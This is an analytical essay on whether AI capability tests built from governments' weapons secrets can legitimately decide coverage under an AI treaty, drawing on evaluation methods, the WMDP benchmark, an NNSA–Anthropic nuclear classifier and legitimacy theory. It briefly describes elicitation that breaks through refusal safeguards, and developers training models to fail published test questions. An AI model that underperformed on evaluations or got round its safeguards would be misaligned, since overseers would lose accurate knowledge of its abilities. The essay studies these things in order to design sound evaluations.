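# Legitimacy of AI capability tests written only by states that hold weapons secrets

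## Capability tests, treaty coverage and weapons secrets

A capability test, also called an evaluation, measures whether an AI model can do a given thing. Some governments already run such tests on new models with the developers' cooperation, partly to check whether the models can help make chemical or biological weapons. Parties to an international treaty could use the results to decide which models to restrict. But a good test of weapon-making ability may draw on knowledge that only a few governments hold and none will publish. Those governments would then write the test, and the other parties would have to accept decisions based on questions they had never read.

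The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats its members unequally, placing different duties on the states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states and on all the others. Whether secret AI tests would repeat that inequality depends a good deal on how testing works. In this section, weapons secrets are a government's non-public knowledge of how nuclear, biological or chemical weapons are made or work. A secret-holding state has weapons secrets relevant to a test, whether or not the NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It becomes an author state when it writes or validates a test that decides what the AI treaty covers.

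### From test items to a threshold

One example is a test of whether a model can teach a beginner to bake bread. The example and its numbers are invented, but its parts follow *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described how it builds its tests.

The test gives the model fifty tasks, called items. In one item, the model is told that a loaf baked after an hour's rise in a kitchen at 16 degrees has a dense, gummy middle, and is asked what went wrong. The testers grade the reply against an answer key, which for this item is a four-point rubric written by a professional baker. The rubric gives one point each for saying that the dough had not risen long enough, blaming the cold kitchen, advising a longer rise or a warmer spot, and explaining how to tell by touch when dough is ready. Multiple-choice questions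 would be easier to mark, but open questions give a fuller picture of what a model can do. A second AI model usually marks the replies using the rubric, after the testers have calibrated its marks against those of human experts.

Suppose the model scores 148 out of 200 points, or 74 per cent. That score means little without a baseline. If beginners with a search engine average 45 per cent and professional bakers average 85, the model is much closer to the professionals. The threshold is the score or finding at which a model counts as covered. If the testers have set it at 70 per cent, this model is covered. They chose that number by judging how much help is too much, because the data alone can't determine it.

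The same model might have scored 58 with a plainer prompt. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes work: rewording the questions, giving the model software tools, training it further on similar tasks, breaking through the safeguards that make it refuse. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might. A low score can therefore mean an incapable model or a half-hearted tester. (Scores can also come out too high, if the testers tune their prompts on the same items they later use for the test.)

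A better way to test whether the model helps beginners bake would be to give one group the model and another only a search engine, then compare their loaves. Evaluators call this a human uplift study. It is slow, so the institute kept it for cases where quicker tests had raised concern. An automated test took one to two weeks from start to report, while the most thorough kind of test could take several weeks for the testing alone. The institute also warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and thought the science too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe. That was before February 2025, and testers may be more confident now. But a treaty that clears a model because of its score is relying on something very close to certification.

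Nobody can run a trial in which beginners try to make a nerve agent with a model's help, so testers use proxy tasks, which are harmless or less harmful stand-ins. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if no model could do the dangerous thing without also being able to do the proxy. If there is another route to the weapon, a model may fail every task and still be able to help someone make it.

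A test's validity is the degree to which it measures the danger it is meant to measure. Its integrity is the assurance that the testers ran the agreed test, unaltered, on the declared model and reported the true result. A test can have integrity but little validity. For example, a baking test made up of questions about the history of the baguette would measure very little of a person's ability to bake, even if it were administered honestly.

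### How a treaty could cover a model

Under a capability-based treaty, a state would declare a new model developed on its territory, an agreed tester would run the capability test, and a treaty body would compare the result with the threshold. The treaty body would then issue a coverage decision, which states whether the model falls under the treaty's obligations.

Treaties bind states, so a company's obligations come through its government. Barnett and Thiergart expect that regulation may require developers to take certain precautions when deploying models with certain capabilities, and they propose that development stop at some predefined capability thresholds. For the developer of a covered model, this could mean a delayed release, a restricted list of customers, or costly protection against theft of the model. Its government would have to pass the necessary law, report to the treaty body,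 admit inspectors and answer for breaches.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed illustration of such duties. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a long international halt to the most advanced AI development. Under the draft agreement, each state promises not to conduct prohibited training or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. Before a monitored training run, the state must report the run and give officials supervised access to the code and data. An international body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. A state found in violation may have to accept further restrictions or give up hardware, and may face sanctions. A government facing these consequences will want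 to know how the tester arrived at a score.

### The cost of a wrong decision

A false positive is a harmless model that the treaty covers. It hurts the developer most, through lost sales and delay, but customers also lose a useful product and the developer's state loses some of the benefit of having the industry. A false negative is a dangerous model that the treaty fails to cover. The resulting weapon may harm people in a country with no AI developer and no part in the test. A state without an AI industry therefore has little to lose from most false positives, beyond access to the models, and a great deal to lose from a false negative. A state with one promising AI company and no weapons secrets has reason to fear both.

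Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. If the testers of the baking model lower theirs from 70 to 60, they will miss fewer capable models and cover more incapable ones. A little arithmetic shows why governments could disagree about where to stop. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous model and *W* the cost of wrongly covering a harmless one. Covering the model has the lower expected cost when

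*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

A government that thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction should want the model covered at any probability above 1 per cent. A government that puts the ratio at 4 to 1 should want it covered only above 20 per cent. If both accept a test result that puts the probability at 10 per cent, the first should want the model covered and the second should not, and neither has made a mistake. Weapons secrets may help in estimating *p*, but they are much less relevant to *W*, which depends on what a state would give up.

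### Why some test material stays secret

A reader could learn how to rescue bread from the baking test's rubric. A rubric for a weapons test would be similarly instructive, because it lists what a complete and correct answer contains, and a reader could learn from it without using the AI model. The test questions can be dangerous too. A question about a particular failure in a particular process reveals that the process is worth attempting and where it tends to go wrong. The AI Security Institute noted that mapping the routes from a model's abilities to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about those routes and the people who might take them. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert malicious actors to a new threat.

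Secrecy also matters because a developer that had the test questions could train its model to fail them. For this reason the institute wanted guarantees that companies would not log its questions. It was still working out how much to tell them so that they would trust its results without learning its full method. This problem will be harder to solve between rival states than between one government and a few companies that had agreed to cooperate.

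Some of this sensitive material is public knowledge rather than a weapons secret. It can be dangerous once collected and organised, and a state with no weapons programme could do that work. An open substitute test, built from public or non-sensitive knowledge, may also be able to replace a test built on secrets. The argument about author states applies to the part of testing where no such substitute is good enough.

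### A design on paper

No treaty yet makes its coverage depend on a test of this kind. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* described it as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI. The convention applies to public bodies and to private companies working with AI on their behalf, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Coverage therefore depends on who is using the system. States must fit their measures to the severity and likelihood of the risks, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. This requirement leaves room for testing but does not make a score decisive.

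Before the November summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the two governments meant to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems. But the agreement that the US Treasury secretary announced afterwards concerned human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with an agreement to continue for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

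Among the proposals, the MIRI draft is useful because it specifies who would run the tests and who would see the results. It determines which models are covered by the amount of computation used in training. It forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to define coverage by capability, but they want to stop dangerous models from being created, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their objection to capability-based coverage is serious for any treaty that aims at prevention. It has less force against a treaty that restricts the release or use of models after training, when they can be tested.

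Under Article XIII, the agreement's technical body may require evaluations of any model trained within the permitted limits. It chooses the methods, and its own officials run the tests. The results inform whether the thresholds need revision. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, half the permitted maximum, was alarmingly capable, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit for every developer in the world, provided that waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it.

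Ordinary parties would see little of the evidence. Under Article XIII, their officials may be informed which tests take place, and the technical body may provide a summary of the results, but they have no right to either. The head of the body can release more only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. Under Article X, the body also passes them everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance, which on a natural reading includes test results. The draft is about superintelligence and does not say that the tests would use weapons secrets, but the two states with greater access are both nuclear-weapon states.

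A state without weapons secrets but with one leading AI company might join a treaty of this general design, with coverage by capability. The treaty body could then send it a page stating that the company's new model scored above the threshold on a test written by an author state, and that the model may not be released. To trust the result, the state would need some assurance of the test's validity and integrity without reading the items or the answer key. If it wanted to challenge the result, its own experts may believe that the model is harmless, but they would not know which answers counted against it. The MIRI draft's disputes article, written mainly for complaints by one party about another, would also give them no obvious way to contest the technical body's own test. A further question is whether the state could help choose the dangers, baselines and threshold before the next model is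 tested.

Even if a state had good reason to trust the test, the other two questions would remain open. Legitimacy is the right of a body or rule to be followed by those it addresses, which is different from being accurate or being obeyed. The state might believe the score and comply for fear of sanctions, but still ask why the state that wrote the test should have set the threshold.

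## Which parts of a test require weapons secrets

The complaint against the states that write the tests assumes that nobody else could write them. An American AI company and an American agency have both made claims close to that. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether AI would share sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes Anthropic's head of national security policy as saying that the federal government had "unique expertise" for evaluating certain risks, and an NNSA official as calling the agency "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". They may well have been right about some of the work, but a test has several parts, and some need secrets more than others.

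To build a capability test, someone has to describe how a model's help could lead to harm, write the items and the answer key, check that the scores reflect the danger, and choose a threshold. In the baking test, suppose a bakery keeps the recipe for one famous loaf secret. Only the bakery can confirm that a model has worked out that recipe, but any competent baker can test whether the model helps beginners make bread. The dispute over which states should write the tests is partly about which of these two tests a treaty needs.

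### The nuclear case

The United States assigned AI tests for nuclear risk to its weapons specialists. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) put the Commerce Department in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of new models for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, but gave nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, which includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA was to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, so the president expected some tests for nuclear risk to work without classified material. Tests could also use restricted data, a legal category that includes information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The NNSA was to complete its first evaluation of a leading model within thirty days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied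 and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve its performance.

By then the NNSA had been testing Claude models for about six months. Its staff spent a year red-teaming them in a secure environment, posing as adversaries and trying to get dangerous help. Anthropic later described the arrangement but didn't disclose the questions or the findings. It said much more about a tool that came out of the work, a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

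The classifier screens for dangerous conversations rather than dangerous abilities, so it is not a capability test. But building it raised the same difficulty, because the people able to build it lacked the secrets, which those who held them could not share.

The NNSA first wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then needed conversations to test the classifier on, but it had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its own information, so neither could freely share its data with the other. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic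 ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the labels the prompts should have. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

On the synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Its only errors were missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all the prompts, so weapons queries must have been about 73 per cent of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still label all 80 correctly about one time in five, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds.

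As expected, the classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons back into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic identified them as harmless using a second tool, which provides more context by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

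An outsider can do this kind of arithmetic, and could also collect complaints from people whose conversations had been wrongly flagged. But an outsider can't examine the indicators, because Anthropic and the NNSA have not published them. The NNSA's judgement shaped the indicators, the example prompts and the check of the labels, so the 94.8 per cent measures agreement with the NNSA. If the agency had overlooked a route to a weapon, or had wrongly treated an ordinary question about reactor fuel as suspicious, the classifier could have copied the mistake and scored just as well. A country with a large civil nuclear industry might care a good deal about the second kind of mistake.

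Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. This would give more developers the tool but would not provide an independent assessment of its indicators.

Anthropic's staff wrote most of the prompts without seeing what the NNSA needed to keep classified. If the same method works for a capability test, a state with weapons secrets could supply guidance and check the answers while other people wrote the items, though the other states would still have to trust the check.

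The account of how harm would occur can be more open. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), published by a disarmament research institute in Vienna, is an accessible guide for diplomats to how AI might affect the development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, from early research to delivery. Drawing on interviews, a survey and a workshop, it concludes that AI has so far brought gradual rather than radical change, partly because many of the physical obstacles remain. A government with no weapons secrets can read this account and dispute it. However, an American defence agency paid for the work, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured specialists who advise or support governments, because there was little historical evidence to analyse. The account may therefore still depend on what people close to secret-holding states believe.

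Testers may also be able to avoid some of the secrets by testing for a different danger. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the same Vienna institute. According to the forum's *Research Update* (2026), experts warned at the outset that progress on nuclear risks was difficult without access to highly classified information. The participants then turned from weapons design to the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. They did so partly because, in the forum's view, the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge.

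This change reduces the need for weapons secrets, but tests now involve facilities' weaknesses and security procedures, which are often sensitive or classified too. The forum said that this made it hard to describe routes to harm, design tests and set meaningful thresholds. But states without nuclear weapons hold some of these secrets. Japan and Canada, for example, presumably each know more about protecting their own reactors than the NNSA does. The forum also hopes to design tests that use no sensitive information.

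A test about theft would suit the danger from terrorists better than the danger from governments. A government that can enrich its own uranium doesn't need to steal any, but it might need help with weapon design. Since the NPT's central purpose was to prevent new nuclear-armed states, the parties to an AI treaty might be reluctant to leave out help to governments. Nobody has yet shown that an open substitute would be good enough for testing help with weapon design.

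### Biology without clearances

The claim that only states with weapons secrets can write the tests is much weaker for biology. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo published in Oxford in January 2025, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept that some tests of biological, chemical or nuclear risk may require classified data. But they warn that the need for security clearances "should not be overestimated". Much of the work on biological tests requires no clearance, because testers can ask about non-sensitive skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.

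In one of their two examples, a test of whether a model can provide detailed instructions for developing advanced biological weapons could require classified information, so they would have governments build it in-house. In the other, a test of whether a model helps people work towards a biological weapon by supplying non-classified information probably requires no secrets, so they recommend that governments pay several outside groups to develop such tests, and perhaps oblige AI companies to develop some as well.

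Their memo also warns that interpreting a test result can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. A state that receives only a score from an author state may therefore not know what the score means, even if it trusts the author completely. Authorship could also become concentrated in a few states for reasons unconnected with weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop the tests that need close access to models, and perhaps run critical tests on behalf of institutes elsewhere.

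Academics and consultants have already built a large open test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The later version used in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has roughly 3,700 questions, including about 1,270 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The benchmark has no nuclear section.

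Li and colleagues first described how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions about knowledge that comes before, sits beside or forms part of the dangerous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers helped to assess the whole set against American export controls. The project cost more than $200,000, which is a small sum for most governments. None of this required a weapons programme, although it did require many specialists. (Most of them worked in the United States, so an open test may also reflect one country's view of the danger.)

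By removing the most sensitive questions, Li and colleagues may have removed the ones that mattered. They gave 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld to two models that had also taken the published biology test, and each model did about equally well on both sets. This is encouraging evidence that open questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. But both models were fairly small, and academics and consultants, rather than a weapons laboratory, had compiled the withheld questions. The comparison therefore shows that the open test tracks sensitive biology as these experts understood it, but can't show that it tracks anything known only to a government.

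WMDP also illustrates how publishing a test could let a dishonest developer train a model to fail only the published questions. Li and colleagues wanted developers to use WMDP for unlearning, a kind of training that removes knowledge from a model. With their method, one model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5 per cent to 29.3, where guessing would get 25. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge barely changed, though it lost much of its basic knowledge of virology. This is a good result if the dangerous knowledge is really gone, and the models' scores on the withheld questions also fell.

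The remedy is to keep some questions private, which doesn't require weapons secrets. An institute in Brazil or Switzerland could commission questions from university virologists and withhold them from the developers being tested. If negotiators confuse withholding a test with basing it on a government's secret knowledge, they may give author states a larger role than their secrets justify.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practical work. Virology experts developed and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the test on an AI model, describes it as having 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so according to the report it measures virology knowledge relevant to the risk, but not whether a model could help someone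 misuse biology from beginning to end.

### A trial in the open

A good score on either test still needs validation, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed may not help a beginner succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a human uplift study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might otherwise have blocked some answers.

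The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They tried five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Hong and colleagues gave them objectives but no instructions for reaching them. Independent assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

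Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 participants in the group with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This gives no sign that the models helped, but with so few successes it can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, and its members tended to get further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

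The trial used models from the middle of 2025, and newer ones could give different results. It is useful here because Hong and colleagues did the validation in the open. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology tests, but they had not turned beginners into competent virologists. Many participants found YouTube more useful than any single model. An officer in a secret weapons programme might have predicted that hands-on skill would be the difficulty, but the researchers found this out without such an officer's help.

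The result should also make governments cautious about secret tests. A question-and-answer test built on classified knowledge could overstate the danger, as an open one does, because a beginner may be unable to use the right answer. Testers who know how to make a weapon do not necessarily know how well a novice can follow a chatbot's instructions, and people without weapons secrets can study that as well as anyone.

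### What open tests may miss

Open tests are proxies, so they can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. A developer might remove the most dangerous papers from the training data, leaving a model that answers virology questions well but weapons questions badly. An open test would then exaggerate the danger. Someone might also train a modest model on leaked documents from a weapons programme, and an open test could miss that danger completely.

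Secrets probably matter most in the answer key. Public descriptions of weapons may contain mistakes, and governments that recognise a mistake have good reason not to correct it. A model graded with an answer key written from public sources would get full marks for repeating the mistake, and might get none for a method that works but has not been published. Only someone with the relevant secrets could grade those two answers correctly. No published study measures how often such grading errors occur. They may be rare in biology, where so much of the underlying science is public, and are easier to imagine in nuclear weapon design.

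Open validation is harder for the steps that come after acquiring dangerous material. Hong and colleagues could study the laboratory work because it had a harmless equivalent, but Bajema and Zarka point out that a weapon also requires delivering the material and keeping control of it, which involve further technical difficulties. A government with records from an old weapons programme may know which of these difficulties its own scientists failed to overcome, something a university would struggle to find out safely or legally.

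The US government evidently thought that unclassified tests would miss something. The Commerce Department's biological and chemical tests were to be unclassified, but Biden also ordered a plan for developing classified ones and a pilot project at the Department of Energy. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported. The agreements do not establish that the test questions depend on weapons secrets, because a classified environment may also protect the companies' models or the results.

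### Who holds the secrets?

A treaty that gave secret-holding states a special role would need a way to recognise them. The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. This date is easy to apply, but it does not reliably identify which states could mark an answer about nuclear weapons today.

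India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though other governments widely assume that it does. All four very probably have the knowledge to write nuclear test items, but the NPT recognises none of them as a nuclear-weapon state. A treaty that let only the five recognised states write the items would select them by legal status, not expertise alone. Admitting every state with the knowledge would reward North Korea for building the weapons that the NPT was meant to prevent. Israel could not volunteer without giving up its official silence.

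South Africa is even harder to classify. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It also destroyed many of the technical records, but the engineers remembered their work. Having started with little in a small programme, they may have understood a beginner's difficulties better than scientists at an American laboratory that has spent decades refining advanced designs. But those engineers are now old, and their knowledge will eventually disappear if nobody records or practises it, so South Africa, which certainly held weapons secrets once, may be ceasing to hold them.

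Whether a state holds the relevant secrets can depend on the test question, because some states have part of the knowledge without ever having had a weapon. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, keep secret the centrifuge technology they developed with Britain to enrich uranium for civil purposes. Their specialists could help write and grade questions about enrichment but might have nothing to add about warhead design.

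There is no official list of states permitted to hold biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids them to every member. The convention does allow protective work, and a laboratory preparing defences may learn unpublished details of how an attack would work. The United States and the Soviet Union also ran large weapons programmes, and their successors may have kept some of the results. Governments have reason to keep quiet about such knowledge, because claiming expertise in biological weapons invites questions about how they acquired it. Biden's memorandum addressed this problem by asking for safeguards so that nobody would mistake classified tests for the development of offensive weapons.

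Chemical weapons are better documented, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and destroy them. The United States, the last declared possessor, finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. The declarations give a rough list of governments that once knew how to make the weapons, but they don't show which governments still know how, and they omit any that never declared their weapons.

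A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by having its parties determine, for each test item, who is able to write it and who is able to check the answer, instead of creating a class of author states. In biology, those able to do so will often include universities. In nuclear weapon design, they may include fewer than a dozen governments, several of which would refuse to discuss the subject with one another.

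The ratings below are inferences from the evidence above. The chemistry ratings are the least certain because chemistry has had no open trial comparable to Hong and colleagues'. The threshold is rated low throughout because setting it is a choice about acceptable risk, though secrets may help people understand what a given score means.

| Domain | Account of harm | Items | Answer key | Validation | Threshold |
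|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Theft of nuclear material and sabotage | Medium, but mainly facility secrets | Medium, but mainly facility secrets | Medium, but mainly facility secrets | Medium, but mainly facility secrets | Low |
| Biology: help with laboratory work | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Biology: advanced weapons and delivery | Medium | High | High | High | Low |
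| Chemical weapons | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

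## What makes a secret test legitimate or illegitimate

If a test really needs weapons secrets, most parties to the treaty will have to accept decisions without being able to read the reasons for them. A defender of such a test might say that it gives the right answers, that nearly every government goes along with it, or that the treaty body has a right to use it. Each of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

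Legitimacy is separate from accuracy and acceptance. A baker who has a rival's bread analysed may correctly find that the flour is contaminated, but the rival is entitled to ignore an order to close, because bakers have no authority over one another. Medieval European courts decided some criminal cases by making the accused carry a hot iron and inspecting the wound a few days later. Many communities accepted the verdicts, although a burn is poor evidence of theft and few people today would say that a court has the right to establish guilt that way. A football referee can be legitimate without being accurate or accepted. If the league appoints her under rules that both clubs have signed, she has the authority to rule on a goal, even when she wrongly disallows it and everyone in the ground is convinced that she took a bribe.

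Strictly speaking, legitimacy belongs to the institution that uses a test, so a "legitimate test" is shorthand for a test on which a treaty body may base decisions that others ought to follow. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. On their account, an institution has the right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of each rule's content. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason of this kind. A government that can't read a test might have one too, and it has few other grounds for complying because it can't judge the test's content.

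### Participation, results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people the rules affect, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve those people's problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between the two, judged by whether officials answer for their decisions, work in the open and consult outsiders. Both scholars wrote about the European Union and its citizens, so their ideas apply less directly to states under an AI treaty.

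An author state will naturally defend its test by its results, arguing that the test catches dangerous models and makes everyone safer, whoever wrote the questions. Scharpf's work gives this argument some support. Schmidt explains that Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely on results because Europeans lacked the shared identity that participation requires. The parties to a global AI treaty would have even less of a shared identity.

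But the results of a capability test are unusually hard to see. If the testers wrongly cover a harmless model, the developer can't release it, so nobody can observe that it would have been harmless in use. If they wrongly clear a dangerous one, the other parties may not find out until after an attack, and perhaps not even then. Ten years without a known attack would therefore be compatible with either an excellent test or a useless one. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, regard good procedure as indispensable where results are indeterminate, especially in the short term. They add that good procedure can't make up for bad results or a lack of participation, while bad procedure can cast doubt on both results and participation.

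Participation matters most where interests conflict. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) points out that speaking of "the people" in the singular hides such conflicts, and that one response is to seek the widest possible agreement among those affected. Although most parties can't help write the secret items, they can help choose the threshold. Governments may dispute that threshold even when they accept the same test result.

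### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

Even if every party consented to the test by ratifying the treaty, that may not make the test legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, don't think state consent is enough. A government that abuses its own citizens can't make an institution legitimate by consenting to it, and a weak state can hardly be said to join the World Trade Organization voluntarily if staying out would do it serious harm. A state that would lose access to American and Chinese AI models by rejecting an AI treaty might be in a similar position. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they add further standards.

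Minimal moral acceptability is the easiest standard to meet. It requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A treaty body that wrongly keeps a chatbot off the market commits a far less serious wrong. But Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that meeting this standard does not answer the complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate global institutions. The complaint against author states is similar, so meeting the standard does little to answer it.

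Comparative benefit is more demanding. An institution has to provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is questionable if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more and switching would not be too burdensome. In biology, university virologists can write and validate tests of whether a model helps with laboratory work. An equivalent secret government test might be no more accurate and would be harder to check, so the treaty body would struggle to justify it. A secret test is much easier to justify for nuclear weapon design, because nobody has shown that an open substitute is good enough. The same treaty could therefore include a legitimate secret test and an illegitimate one, both written by the same state.

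Institutional integrity, which is broader than the integrity of a single test, requires an institution to do roughly what it claims to do. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A treaty body would fail in the same way if it applied the threshold leniently to models from the states that wrote the test.

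Outsiders could look for favouritism without reading any test items. Suppose the body covers 4 of 20 models from author states and 12 of 20 from elsewhere. If origin made no difference, a gap at least that large in the author states' favour would occur by chance about one time in 90. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as more cautious training by the author states' companies, but the body would owe the other parties that explanation.

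These standards are of little use if outsiders can't tell whether an institution meets them. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to give usable information both to those who hold them to account and to outsiders who may think the wrong people have that role. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, since the United States and China would see far more of the evidence than the other parties.

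Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information that outsiders need. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who has good reason to suspect a car that the seller won't let a mechanic examine.

Read strictly, this would condemn almost any secret test. But the buyer's suspicion makes sense only because an honest seller would have no reason to refuse. A state would refuse to publish the questions in a nuclear test whether the test was excellent or dreadful, so the refusal is very weak evidence of the test's quality. But an honest author could usually publish the error rates at little risk, so the other parties should be suspicious of one that didn't. Buchanan and Keohane don't draw this distinction, but it fits their view that the presumption in favour of transparency is very strong but can be rebutted.

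They also allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of the three substantive standards, if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to correct the failure. States that write the tests would be tempted to rely on this exception indefinitely.

### Is a secret test a secret law?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller told a story about a king named Rex who wrote a legal code but had little confidence in it. Rex announced that he would decide his subjects' disputes by the code and keep its contents secret. To his surprise, they resented this. A developer that had to obey a secret test could make the same complaint:

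1. A rule can bind people only if they can find out what it requires of them.
2. A treaty restricts "dangerous" models, and the capability test fixes what "dangerous" means.
3. The developer and its government can't read the test.
4. They therefore can't find out what the rule requires, and it doesn't bind them.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, sets out several arguments for the first premise. Joseph Raz held that nothing can have authority over people with whom it can't communicate. Christopher Kutz argued that law is supposed to coordinate people's behaviour, which is difficult if they don't know what it requires. He also argued that citizens who don't know what their state is doing can't tell whether they agree with it.

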